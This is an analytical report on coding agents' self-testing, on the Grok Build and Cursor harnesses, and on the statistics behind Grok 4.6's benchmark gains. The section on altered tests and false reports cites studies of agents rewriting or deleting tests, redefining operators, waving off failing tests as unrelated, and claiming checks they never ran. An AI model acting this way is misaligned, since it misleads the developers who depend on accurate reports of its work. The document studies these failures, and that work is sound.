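An agent can understand a request perfectly and still write tests that miss most faults. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents detailed specifications for 165 command-line applications and asked for complete sets of tests. It then ran those tests on an average of 74 faulty versions of each application, each of which broke a single requirement. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the faults, GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, and the other four models' tests each caught less than 40%.

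The agents seemed to understand the specifications. When Claude Opus 5 wrote the applications itself, its programs passed 91.8% of the reference tests, and 96.1% of the tests it wrote were valid, meaning that the correct program passed them. But the agents didn't try enough combinations of inputs. For example, a code search tool has to accept several files at once, and its faulty version ignored the second. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault by testing with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested with one and missed it. More reasoning effort helped, with GPT-5.6 Sol catching 31.3% of faults at the low setting and 46.5% at extra high.

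If the tests missed wrong patches as often as Claude Opus 5's tests missed faults in TestSuiteBench, a patch that passed in the Bayes example would have a 76% chance of being correct. That figure is probably too high, because the faults in TestSuiteBench came from a separate process and the agent writing the tests had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In FeatureArc, the errors were the agents' own, and a pass was much weaker evidence that the code was correct.

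A patch can also pass a test without fixing the bug. Gao describes a Django issue where the flush command, which should push waiting text out immediately, had no effect. In two runs, the model Qwen3-Coder wrote a patch that flushed after every write but left the flush command broken. The patch passed the official test, which wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and checked only that a flush had happened at some point. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the call to flush, the patch failed.

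### Altered tests, skipped checks and false reports

An agent can also make a test pass by changing the test, which is the right fix when the expected result was wrong. The benchmark ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the written request, so any pass must come from a shortcut. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports that the shortcuts found with ImpossibleBench ranged from deleting tests to redefining operators, the symbols that code uses for operations such as comparing two values. In a simpler case from *Scientific Coding*, the agent revised its tests until they passed and left the code unchanged. The code then failed three of the five benchmark checks.

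Some agents don't retest their code after changing it, and others dismiss failing tests. In 15 of the 249 failed runs in *Scientific Coding*, the agent changed its code after testing it and submitted the new version without checking it again. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended on a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or existed before its changes. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code it started from, but did so in only 23 of those cases.

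Agents also report checks they never ran. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports by coding agents from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Completely invented checks seem to be a small part of the problem. In a separate set of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then conceded were wrong, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, 6.2% misreported the result of a check, and 3.8% misdescribed what the agent had done. In one of these cases, a plugin passed a quick startup test that used a stand-in for the real service. The agent said the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

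*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work, and that share grew over time even as objections became rarer overall. Among episodes where the record showed how the problem ended, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 2.99%. This figure understates how often agents correct themselves, because the sample excludes mistakes the agent caught before anyone complained.

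### Whether more testing leads to better code

Chen and colleagues found little benefit from having agents write more tests. They first examined published records of six models working on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, in a simple harness that left testing largely to the model. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because those two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran four of the six models on the same issues with changed instructions and compared the results with the published runs.

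| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new test files | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new test files | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total did not change, because it solved 27 issues that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

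This is good evidence that extra test files are often a waste of tokens on short bug fixes. It is much weaker evidence against checking in general, because agents under either instruction could still run the project's existing tests or try out code with a quick command. The experiment also can't rule out a modest loss, since the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 better. The tasks were also short. GPT-5.2 needed about 20 model calls per issue, and the error calculation predicts only a small gain from checking at that length.

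Sion and April tested whether a second copy of a model writes better tests than the copy that built the program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services, each with ten requirements, along with tests for them, and repeated this five times. They ran the tests on versions with 46 planted faults. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. The second copy, which worked from the specification before it saw the code, caught 95.4%. The builder's score is much higher than any in TestSuiteBench, probably because the programs were much smaller.

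The builder had usually handled the subtle cases correctly but not tested them. All 15 of its finished programs were correct, so the better tests had no bugs to find, though they could catch a later change that broke one of those cases. But the second copy used about 126,000 extra tokens per program, and its tests would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, even after the researchers allowed for a fault in their own test runner.

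GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, caught 85.1% of the faults, the same share as the builder's own tests. That seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models are better at judging solutions from other model families than their own. But the study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task.

The Anthropic engineer found that a separate evaluator helped more when the task was harder for the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught significant faults throughout the build. Claude Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably by itself, so the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on those parts but still helped on parts at the limit of the model's ability.

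## Running the model in Cursor and Grok Build

Developers could run Grok 4.6 in two tools that its makers controlled, Grok Build and Cursor. Such tools carry out the model's commands, but they can also block edits, ask for approval or send the work to a second agent for checking. Some of the testing in a long run may therefore come from the tool instead of the model. Cursor and Grok Build were still separate products in August 2026, but SpaceX now calls both Grok Build.

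### Plans, permissions and hooks in Grok Build

In plan mode, Grok Build blocks every tool that writes files, except for writing the plan itself, according to Tech Dev Notes' (2026) copy of SpaceXAI's documentation. The agent can still read the project and ask questions. SpaceXAI's *Bring Grok to your computer* explains that the user then approves the plan, comments on individual steps or rewrites it. Its example is a plan to change a website's login system, which names the file for the new code and the old check that code will replace.

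A plan lets the user catch a misunderstanding, such as the wrong rule for the median of an even-length list, before the agent builds it into both the code and the tests.

By default, Grok Build asks for permission for each tool call, which would stop an agent from testing its work overnight. Users can skip these prompts by turning on the always-approve setting. Developers can also add hooks, which are scripts that Grok Build runs when the agent edits a file or calls a tool. For example, a hook can run the project's tests after every edit, even if the model doesn't run them itself.

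### Parallel agents in separate worktrees

For larger tasks, Grok Build can start several subagents at once. Each has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), so it can read dozens of files without filling the main agent's window. SpaceXAI suggests using subagents for research, testing and code review.

Agents that share a folder can disrupt each other. If one runs the tests while another is halfway through rewriting the median function, the tests may fail only because the rewrite is unfinished. Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, can prevent this with a **worktree**, a second folder with its own copy of the project's files and the same version history. According to SpaceXAI's *Worktrees* (2026), a new worktree in Grok Build starts from the current state of the project, including changes the user hasn't committed (saved to the history).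 Subagents can request a worktree when the main agent gives them parallel work.

Someone still has to merge the results with ordinary Git commands, and tests that passed in each worktree may fail after the merge. Suppose one agent renames the function from "median" to "middle" and updates every call to it, while another adds a report page that calls "median". Both sets of tests pass. Git can merge the changes without a warning if they touch different files, but the report page then calls a function that no longer exists. The agent has to test the merged version to find the fault.

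### Long runs with /goal

SpaceXAI added a mode for long unattended runs on 22 June 2026, before it released either model. The user types /goal and an objective, such as moving a login module to a new API. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing /goal* (2026), the agent plans an approach, turns it into a checklist and works until the task is "completed and verified". It can verify its work by reviewing code, inspecting web pages or running scripts. The user can add instructions during the run, pause it and resume it later.

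Grok Build also uses a separate verifier to check the working agent's output. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 9fabadea800f* (2026), a changelog for the version of 16 August, lists separate prompts for a planner and the verifier. In that version, SpaceXAI gave the verifier different instructions for code changes, analysis and research, and a way to recheck only what had changed since the last attempt. SpaceXAI also tightened the wording on honest tests.

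This makes it harder to tell what the model contributes. A developer who moved from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 in mid-August and saw more checking in /goal runs may have been seeing the effect of the new prompts. The new prompts came too late to explain what SpaceXAI's staff had noticed by 12 August, but the company didn't say which harness or mode its staff were using, and /goal already had a verifier.

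A separate verifier may well be useful, since in Sion and April's experiment a second copy of the same model caught more planted faults than the builder's own tests did. But Greyling warns in *Goal Engineering* that a goal with an implementer and a verifier working over dozens of turns will use up a subscription's allowance much faster than a single chat. He adds that users still need to read the code themselves.

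### The open-source release

SpaceXAI published Grok Build's source code on 15 July 2026, a week after it released Grok 4.5. The code includes the agent loop, the tools for editing files and running commands, the terminal interface and the extension system, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026). Users can compile the tool and connect it to a model running on their own computers.

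The company presented the code release as a way to make the harness more reliable. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) reports that the day before the release, users had found that running the tool in a folder could upload the whole folder to the company's cloud storage. One user reported that it had uploaded their SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and a password database. SpaceXAI disabled the uploads, and Musk promised to delete the data. Willison presumes that the company released the code to regain trust.

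He counted 844,530 lines of Rust code, somewhat fewer than in Codex, OpenAI's rival terminal tool. He also found the main system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. Outsiders can therefore read any instructions it contains about testing. They can also run Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 in the same version of the harness, which would remove one of the main difficulties in comparing how often the two models test their work.

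### Cursor's agent in the editor, terminal and cloud

Cursor offers its agent in the editor, on the command line and in the cloud. In the editor, a developer can watch the changes appear and step in. The command-line version suits people who work in a terminal or want to start the agent from a script. A cloud agent runs on a remote machine, so it can keep going after the developer closes their laptop.

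Cloud agents can also run the software they have changed and record the result. A recording is better evidence than a written report because a reviewer can see that the agent opened the page and clicked the button, but it covers only what the agent tried.

### How much of a score comes from the harness

A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. The same model's score can change a lot between harnesses because they offer different tools, stop runs at different points, and give the model different instructions about testing.

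Grok 4.5 has two quite different scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of repository tasks. It solved 62.0% of version 1.0 when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran each model in its provider's own harness. It solved 53% of version 1.1, for which the benchmark's creator, Datacurve, used mini-swe-agent, a small harness that doesn't belong to any model provider.

The benchmark version changed along with the harness, so the nine-point drop doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. However, SpaceXAI lists three other models with scores on both versions, and all three improved.

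| Model | Version 1.0, provider's harness | Version 1.1, mini-swe-agent | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1% | 70.0% | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 67.0% | +2.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | 53.0% | −9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 59.0% | +3.2 |

Grok 4.5 lost about 12 points relative to the average change for the other three models. A generally harder benchmark wouldn't produce this pattern. Grok 4.5 most likely lost ground because it relied more on its own harness than the other models did on theirs, though the new version of the benchmark may also have changed tasks that suited it.

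Grok 4.6's largest coding gain was on DeepSWE 1.1 in mini-swe-agent, where it scored 65.9%, against 54.0% for Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI's August card puts the older model's score one point higher than its July card does). SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 on example trajectories from several harnesses, so part of the 11.9-point gain could come from coping better with an unfamiliar harness. A developer who always works in Grok Build might therefore see a smaller improvement.

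SpaceXAI used four harnesses for Grok 4.6's six coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Harness for Grok 4.6 | Organization that ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Cursor | Cursor |
| APEX-SWE | Terminus-2 | Mercor |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Grok Build | Cognition |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | mini-swe-agent | Datacurve |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | Grok Build | Abundant AI |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Grok Build | Harbor |

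On SWE-Marathon, each rival ran in its own provider's harness, so those scores compare models and harnesses together. The harness matters less when comparing the two Groks, as long as both used the same version of it. But SpaceXAI doesn't give version numbers for Grok Build and was changing the tool throughout the summer.

### Whether the gains come from more computation

A model can often score higher by thinking for longer, trying more approaches or running more tests. If Grok 4.6 needed its extra-high effort setting to outperform Grok 4.5, which had no such setting, its advantage would come partly from using more compute on each task.

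Extra-high effort adds only about one point on the two coding benchmarks where SpaceXAI reports both settings. It makes a much bigger difference on EEBench, a test of electronic circuit design.

| Benchmark | Grok 4.5, high | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.6, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 66.7% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54.0% | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| EEBench | 50.9% | 53.0% | 60.0% |

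At its best, Grok 4.6 scores 4.1 points higher than Grok 4.5 on CursorBench and 13 points higher on DeepSWE. The extra setting accounts for 0.9 of those points on CursorBench and 1.1 on DeepSWE, so Grok 4.6 achieves most of its coding improvement at high effort.

That doesn't fully answer the question, because "high" is only a label. SpaceXAI could have trained Grok 4.6 to think for longer at that setting than Grok 4.5 did. A fair comparison needs the tokens, steps and cost per task for both models at high effort, and the published numbers are incomplete:

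| Measure | Grok 4.5, high | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.6, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per CursorBench task | Plotted, no exact figure | Plotted, no exact figure | 41,136 |
| Steps per CursorBench task | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

SpaceXAI compared the efficiency of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 with that of other frontier models, not with each other. It said that Grok 4.5 reached results in half as many steps as those models, and that Grok 4.6 used fewer steps and output tokens than they did.

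Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $0.84 per task for Grok 4.6 on its Intelligence Index, which tests much more than coding. Grok 4.6 scored five points higher than Grok 4.5, but Artificial Analysis did not report the older model's cost alongside that result. On AA-Briefcase, the company's benchmark of long office projects, Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns (calls to the model) per task and Claude Opus 5 took about 103. The two models ran at different settings, with Claude at its maximum effort.

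Artificial Analysis also gives averages of about 0.5 billion input tokens for Grok 4.6 and 2 billion for Claude Opus 5. These can't be averages per task, because Grok 4.6 accepts at most 500,000 tokens at a time and could use no more than 26.5 million in 53 turns. They may be totals for the whole benchmark. If so, Grok 4.6 used about a quarter as many input tokens as Claude Opus 5 in about half as many turns, so its average prompt was about half as long.

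The new effort setting therefore explains little of the coding gain, but the published figures don't rule out that Grok 4.6 does more work than Grok 4.5 at high effort. More self-testing would tend to use more tokens, unless the model saved tokens elsewhere by making fewer mistakes.

### Prices and the cost of one long run

Both models cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Once a prompt to Grok 4.6 reaches 200,000 tokens, SpaceXAI doubles the price of every token in that request.

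On long runs, the price of cached input matters more than either of those basic rates. The model doesn't retain the conversation between calls, so the harness resends all of it at every step. SpaceXAI's servers can reuse their earlier processing of the unchanged part, and the company charges less for those tokens, at $0.50 per million for Grok 4.6.

Sources list two cached rates for Grok 4.5, and both seem to have been correct at the time. LLM Reference (2026) listed $0.50 on launch day, while SpaceXAI's official page, *Grok 4.5*, lists $0.30. Kharisma (2026), in *Grok 4.6 pricing 2026*, explains that SpaceXAI lowered the rate to $0.30 after launch and then released Grok 4.6 at the old rate of $0.50. By August, Grok 4.6 therefore cost more than Grok 4.5 to run on cached input, though its basic prices were the same.

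Suppose an agent works for 200 steps, and its prompt starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 800 at each step, to about 180,000. The total input is sn + gn(n − 1)/2, where s is the starting prompt, g is the growth per step and n is the number of steps. This is about 20 million tokens, although no single prompt exceeds 180,000. Suppose also that the agent writes 500 tokens per step, or 100,000 in all, and that 90% of the input comes from the cache. Kharisma reports a cache rate of 90.3% for real Grok 4.6 traffic on the main endpoint of the reseller OpenRouter.

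| Part of the bill | Tokens | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 18 million | $5.40 | $9.00 |
| Other input | 2 million | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Output | 100,000 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Total | 20.1 million | $10.00 | $13.60 |

Grok 4.6 costs 36% more than Grok 4.5 for identical work. It would have to finish in about 168 steps instead of 200 to cost the same. It might, since a model that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer repairs, but nobody has published the step counts needed to check.

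Continuing the run for another 100 steps, with prompts averaging 250,000 tokens, would add $33.10 for Grok 4.6 at the same cache rate and output per step. That is more than twice the cost of the first 200 steps.

Self-testing adds to the bill partly because the harness sends a test's output again at every later step. If a test prints 5,000 tokens at step 50 of a 200-step session, they are sent again in each of the remaining 150 steps. If the cache serves every repeat, that one test adds about 38 cents for Grok 4.6 and 23 cents for Grok 4.5. Catching a serious fault is easily worth that much, but dozens of long printouts aren't worth what they add.

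The harness can limit the expense. Grok Build has a command that condenses the conversation, and a subagent can run the tests in its own context window and return a summary. Either method can lose information, such as the line of output that shows why a test failed.

### One name for both tools

SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). According to Faisal (2026), in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*, the Cursor editor became the Grok Build desktop app, and the terminal tool became its companion. Developers who call the agent by typing "@Cursor" have until 7 December to switch to "@Build".

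SpaceX also rebuilt the app and says the new version is three to ten times faster. A small team expected the work to take several months but finished it in a few weeks using the tool's own agents. The new window for managing agents is in open beta. Smith (2026) argues in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in this kind of development.

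Users can still choose models from other companies. The terminal tool now supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). In August, OpenAI proposed ending access to its models on 12 November because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). AlternativeTo reports that access continues for now, with no new end date.

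The terminal tool kept its interface but now runs on Cursor's agent harness, so a developer who tries Grok 4.6 there today is using a different harness from the one used for its August scores on FrontierCode, SWE-Marathon and Terminal-Bench 3.0.

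## Coding scores on repository tasks

Grok 4.6 scored higher than Grok 4.5 on four benchmarks in which an agent works on a repository, which is a software project's code and its version history. The gain on DeepSWE is too large to be due to chance. The other three gains are much smaller, and two of them are harder to interpret. Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included code that helped it on CursorBench, and its APEX-SWE score changed between the two model cards by almost as much as Grok 4.6's gain.

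SpaceXAI published these scores at launch, with both models at high effort:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Change in points | Fall in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54.0% | 65.9% | +11.9 | 26% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 56.6% | 61.3% | +4.7 | 11% |
| CursorBench 3.2 | 66.7% | 69.9% | +3.2 | 10% |
| APEX-SWE | 53.6% | 56.4% | +2.8 | 6% |

The failure rate is 100% minus the score. On DeepSWE, it fell from 46% for Grok 4.5 to 34.1% for Grok 4.6, so Grok 4.6 failed about a quarter fewer attempts. FrontierCode gives partial credit, so its failure rate is the share of credit a model missed, not the share of tasks it failed.

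### DeepSWE

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects, written in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. The agent receives a working project and instructions for a substantial change. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an unofficial guide, puts the median length of the instructions at 273 words. The median reference solution adds 612 lines of code, and the median task has 38 hidden tests.

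For each task, Datacurve wrote a program by hand that checks how the changed software behaves, so an agent can organize its code differently from the reference solution and still pass. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each model attempts the full set four times in mini-swe-agent. Running out of time or overflowing the context window counts as a failure, but Datacurve excludes attempts that fail because of a provider error.

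The benchmark's main advantage is that it resists **contamination**, which happens when a model has already seen a test's answers, usually in its training data. Benchmarks built from old bug reports are vulnerable because the developers' fixes are public. Datacurve wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. According to *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), the tasks have no published solution for an agent to retrieve. The agent also works without internet access.

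Version 1.1 blocks some other shortcuts, according to Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026). Datacurve deletes the project's history after the task's starting point, in case a similar change appears there. It tests only the code the agent committed, in a fresh environment, so an agent can't pass by tampering with the testing software. Datacurve also searched the original projects in early June and found no changes resembling its tasks.

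This protection weakened once the benchmark became public. By mid-June 2026, anyone could run the tasks and browse other agents' attempts at them. Grok 4.6's supplemental training used data from as late as June. Nothing suggests that this data included DeepSWE, but SpaceXAI doesn't mention filtering it out in its account of the training.

Some of the graders may also have been faulty. *Auditing DeepSWE* reports that in an outside check of the original version, four of the 113 reference solutions failed their own tests. A grader that rejects the reference solution may also reject a correct patch. Datacurve may have fixed this in version 1.1, when it repaired outdated dependencies and removed unreliable tests. Any remaining faults would probably affect both Groks similarly.

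Part of the 11.9-point gain may still come from the change of harness. Grok 4.5 scored nine points lower on the new version than on version 1.0, and the new version alone probably didn't cause that drop. When Datacurve compared ten combinations of model and effort on both versions, none fell by more than 3.8 points.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

A patch can pass every test and still be rejected by the maintainers who decide which changes a project merges. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and would have rejected many that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

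Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The agent gets a short description of the change and the project's rules on testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. It tested Grok 4.6 in Grok Build.

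Each task has a list of criteria. Some are ordinary tests that the new code works and the old features still work. If a correct patch uses different function names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests. Other criteria limit which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A language model also reviews the code's style and design against the maintainer's instructions.

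The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. Suppose an agent repairs the median function from the earlier example and adds a test that expects 1 for the list [1, 1]. The broken function already returns 1 for that list, so the test would pass on the original code and the grader would reject the test.

The maintainer marks the most important criteria as blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns a weighted share of the points for the criteria it meets.

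In an example from Lu and colleagues, the agent had to send all warnings in a C++ project through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but the patch failed a blocker because if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

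Grok 4.6's score of 61.3% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 61.3% of its patches. If version 1.1 uses the same scoring rule, at least 61.3% of the patches must have cleared every blocker, because no patch can earn more than full marks. For example, if the passing patches earned 85% of the points on average, about 72% of all patches would have passed.

The gain could also come from either more passing patches or higher scores for the patches that pass. If passing patches averaged 85% for both models, the pass rate would have risen from about 67% to 72%. If both models passed 70% of the time, the average score of a passing patch would have risen from 81% to 88%, and Grok 4.6 would write tidier code but solve no more tasks. SpaceXAI published only the overall scores, so readers can't tell which happened.

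SpaceXAI also reported results only for the Extended set, which contains all 150 tasks. Cognition has sets of the hardest 100 and hardest 50 tasks. On the first version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks. A gain on the full set could come mostly from easy or moderately difficult tasks.

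### CursorBench and Cursor's own code

Cursor built CursorBench from its users' and developers' work in the editor, and it tested both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 in its own harness. Epoch AI describes the tasks as deliberately ambiguous and spread over several files. They include finding bugs, editing and reorganizing code, planning changes and reviewing other people's work. In version 3.2, Cursor added problems on following instructions and using advanced tools. On its leaderboard, Cursor doesn't state how many tasks the benchmark has.

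The CursorBench comparison between Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.5 is flawed because Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase. Cursor disclosed this when Grok 4.5 came out, and said it gave the model an advantage on the benchmark but didn't know how large. So it left CursorBench out of its launch results while it worked on a larger update of the benchmark. Grok 4.5 later appeared on the Cursor leaderboard with an asterisk and the same warning.

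The advantage implies that at least some of the tasks involve Cursor's own code. A model trained on that code may not need to search for the file that controls a feature or work out how the parts fit together, as another model would. If the snapshot was newer than some of the tasks, it could even contain their solutions, but Cursor hasn't said whether it did.

This would inflate Grok 4.5's score and make Grok 4.6's improvement look smaller than it was. If the snapshot added c points to Grok 4.5's score and Grok 4.6 kept a share k of that benefit, the real gain is the published 3.2 points plus c(1 − k). For example, if the snapshot added 3 points, the real gain is 6.2 points if Grok 4.6 kept none of the benefit, 4.7 if it kept half, and 3.2 if it kept all of it. The published gain would be too high only if the snapshot helped Grok 4.6 more than it helped Grok 4.5.

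Cursor said it had removed the data "for future models", which should include Grok 4.6. But removing a file from a dataset doesn't remove what a network has already learned from it. The two models probably share a pretrained network, so Grok 4.6 would have inherited the knowledge if the snapshot was in the pretraining data. If the snapshot was added later, with the rest of Cursor's data, SpaceXAI could have avoided passing on the knowledge directly by starting again from the clean pretrained network. Even then, Grok 4.6 learned from trajectories that Grok 4.5 had written, and some of these may have reflected Grok 4.5's knowledge of Cursor's code. Neither the Grok 4.6 model card's passage on CursorBench nor the Cursor launch article addresses whether Grok 4.6 has this knowledge.

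Newer versions of the benchmark might have settled it, but Cursor doesn't list Grok 4.5 on the leaderboard for version 4.0 or 4.1.

| Model and effort | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 66.7% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Grok 4.6, high | 69.9% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 70.8% | 41.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
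| Claude Opus 5, max | 70.0% | 46.6% | Not listed |

At extra-high effort, Grok 4.6 was 0.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on version 3.2 and 5.2 points behind on version 4.0. This change would fit with Grok 4.6 having kept some familiarity with the older tasks. But Cursor also added much longer problems in version 4.0, and Grok 4.6 may be weaker at those. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol does little to show which explanation is right, since Grok 4.6 fell slightly behind it on version 4.0 and then moved 3.4 points ahead on version 4.1.

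Cursor changed its benchmark less between versions 4.0 and 4.1, revising the instruction-following problems and giving agents more time. Grok 4.6's score at extra-high effort rose by 2.9 points, nearly as much as the 3.2-point gap between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 on version 3.2.

On the version 3.2 leaderboard, Grok 4.5 at high effort averaged 19,521 output tokens and 33 steps per task, figures that are not in SpaceXAI's cards. Grok 4.6 at extra high effort used more than twice as many tokens.

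### APEX-SWE

Mercor created APEX-SWE and ran the published tests. The benchmark has two kinds of task. In integration tasks, the agent has to make separate pieces of software work together. In observability tasks, it diagnoses a failure from telemetry, the logs and measurements a running system produces. SpaceXAI chose the benchmark because companies increasingly use coding agents for this kind of maintenance, which most coding tests don't cover. Mercor tested Grok 4.6 in the Terminus-2 harness and reported pass@1. SpaceXAI doesn't say how many tasks the benchmark has.

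Grok 4.6's gain of 2.8 points is the smallest of the four, and the benchmark's scores have not been stable. Grok 4.5 scored 51.2% in the July card that SpaceXAI published for it and 53.6% in the August card for Grok 4.6. Three rival models also appear in both cards at the same effort setting:

| Model and effort | July card | August card | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 51.2% | 53.6% | +2.4 |
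| Claude Fable 5, max | 54.8% | 58.8% | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 39.7% | 45.8% | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 40.8% | 37.0% | −3.8 |

All three rivals' scores changed by more than the 2.8-point gap between the two Groks. SpaceXAI doesn't explain the changes, which could come from repeated runs, revised tasks or a new version of the harness. Easier tasks alone can't explain them, because GPT-5.5's score fell.

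Grok 4.6 scored 5.2 points higher on APEX-SWE than Grok 4.5 did in July. The August comparison is probably fairer, since Mercor is more likely to have tested both models under the same conditions. Both comparisons are weak evidence of an improvement.

### How much of the gain could be chance

A model that scores 56.6% on 150 tasks might score a few points higher or lower on another 150 tasks of the same kind. The **standard error** measures the typical size of that variation. If each task is pass or fail and the model tries it once, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks.

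For FrontierCode, this gives a standard error of about 4 points for each Grok. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 5.7 points here, which is larger than the 4.7-point gain. A 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, would run from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16.

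This calculation exaggerates the uncertainty. Scores usually vary less with partial credit than with strict pass-or-fail grading. More importantly, the two models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the tasks on which the models' results differ.

If Grok 4.5 solved 85 of the 150 tasks and Grok 4.6 solved 92, the gain would be 7 tasks, or 4.7 percentage points. The standard error of the gain, as a fraction of all tasks, is √(d − g²/n)/n, where n is the number of tasks, d is the number that only one model solves, and g is the net gain in tasks.

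| Tasks only Grok 4.6 solves | Tasks only Grok 4.5 solves | Standard error of the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33 | 5.7 |
| 24 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 13 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.0 |

The top row shows roughly what would happen if the two models' successes were independent. To be statistically significant by the usual standard, the gain has to be at least about twice its standard error, which is possible only if the models' results differ on no more than about 13 tasks.

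Such close agreement is unlikely with only one attempt per task. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 different instructions about writing tests, its results changed on 54 of 500 issues. At the same rate, results would change on about 16 of 150 tasks on FrontierCode, and two different models would probably disagree more often.

Repeated runs average out luck. Lu and colleagues report that Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting. If all the variation came from luck, five runs would reduce the standard error from 5.7 points to 2.5. But much of the variation comes from task difficulty, as Claude Opus 4.8 shows by scoring about 87% on the easiest third of tasks and 13% on the hardest third. If half the variation is luck, the error from luck alone falls to about 1.8 points, and the 4.7-point gain is more than twice that.

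Grok 4.6 is therefore probably better than Grok 4.5 on these 150 tasks. It is less certain that it would also do better on new tasks, because repeated runs of the same tasks don't show how the models would do on others. A paired comparison would require Cognition to publish the results for each task.

The DeepSWE gain of 11.9 points is much more secure. With one attempt at each of 113 tasks, and the two models' results treated as independent, the standard error would be 6.5 points and the gain would fall just short of significance. But the gain would be significant if the models had even a modest tendency to pass and fail the same tasks. Their results would have to differ on about 48 tasks or fewer, compared with the roughly 55 expected if they were unrelated.

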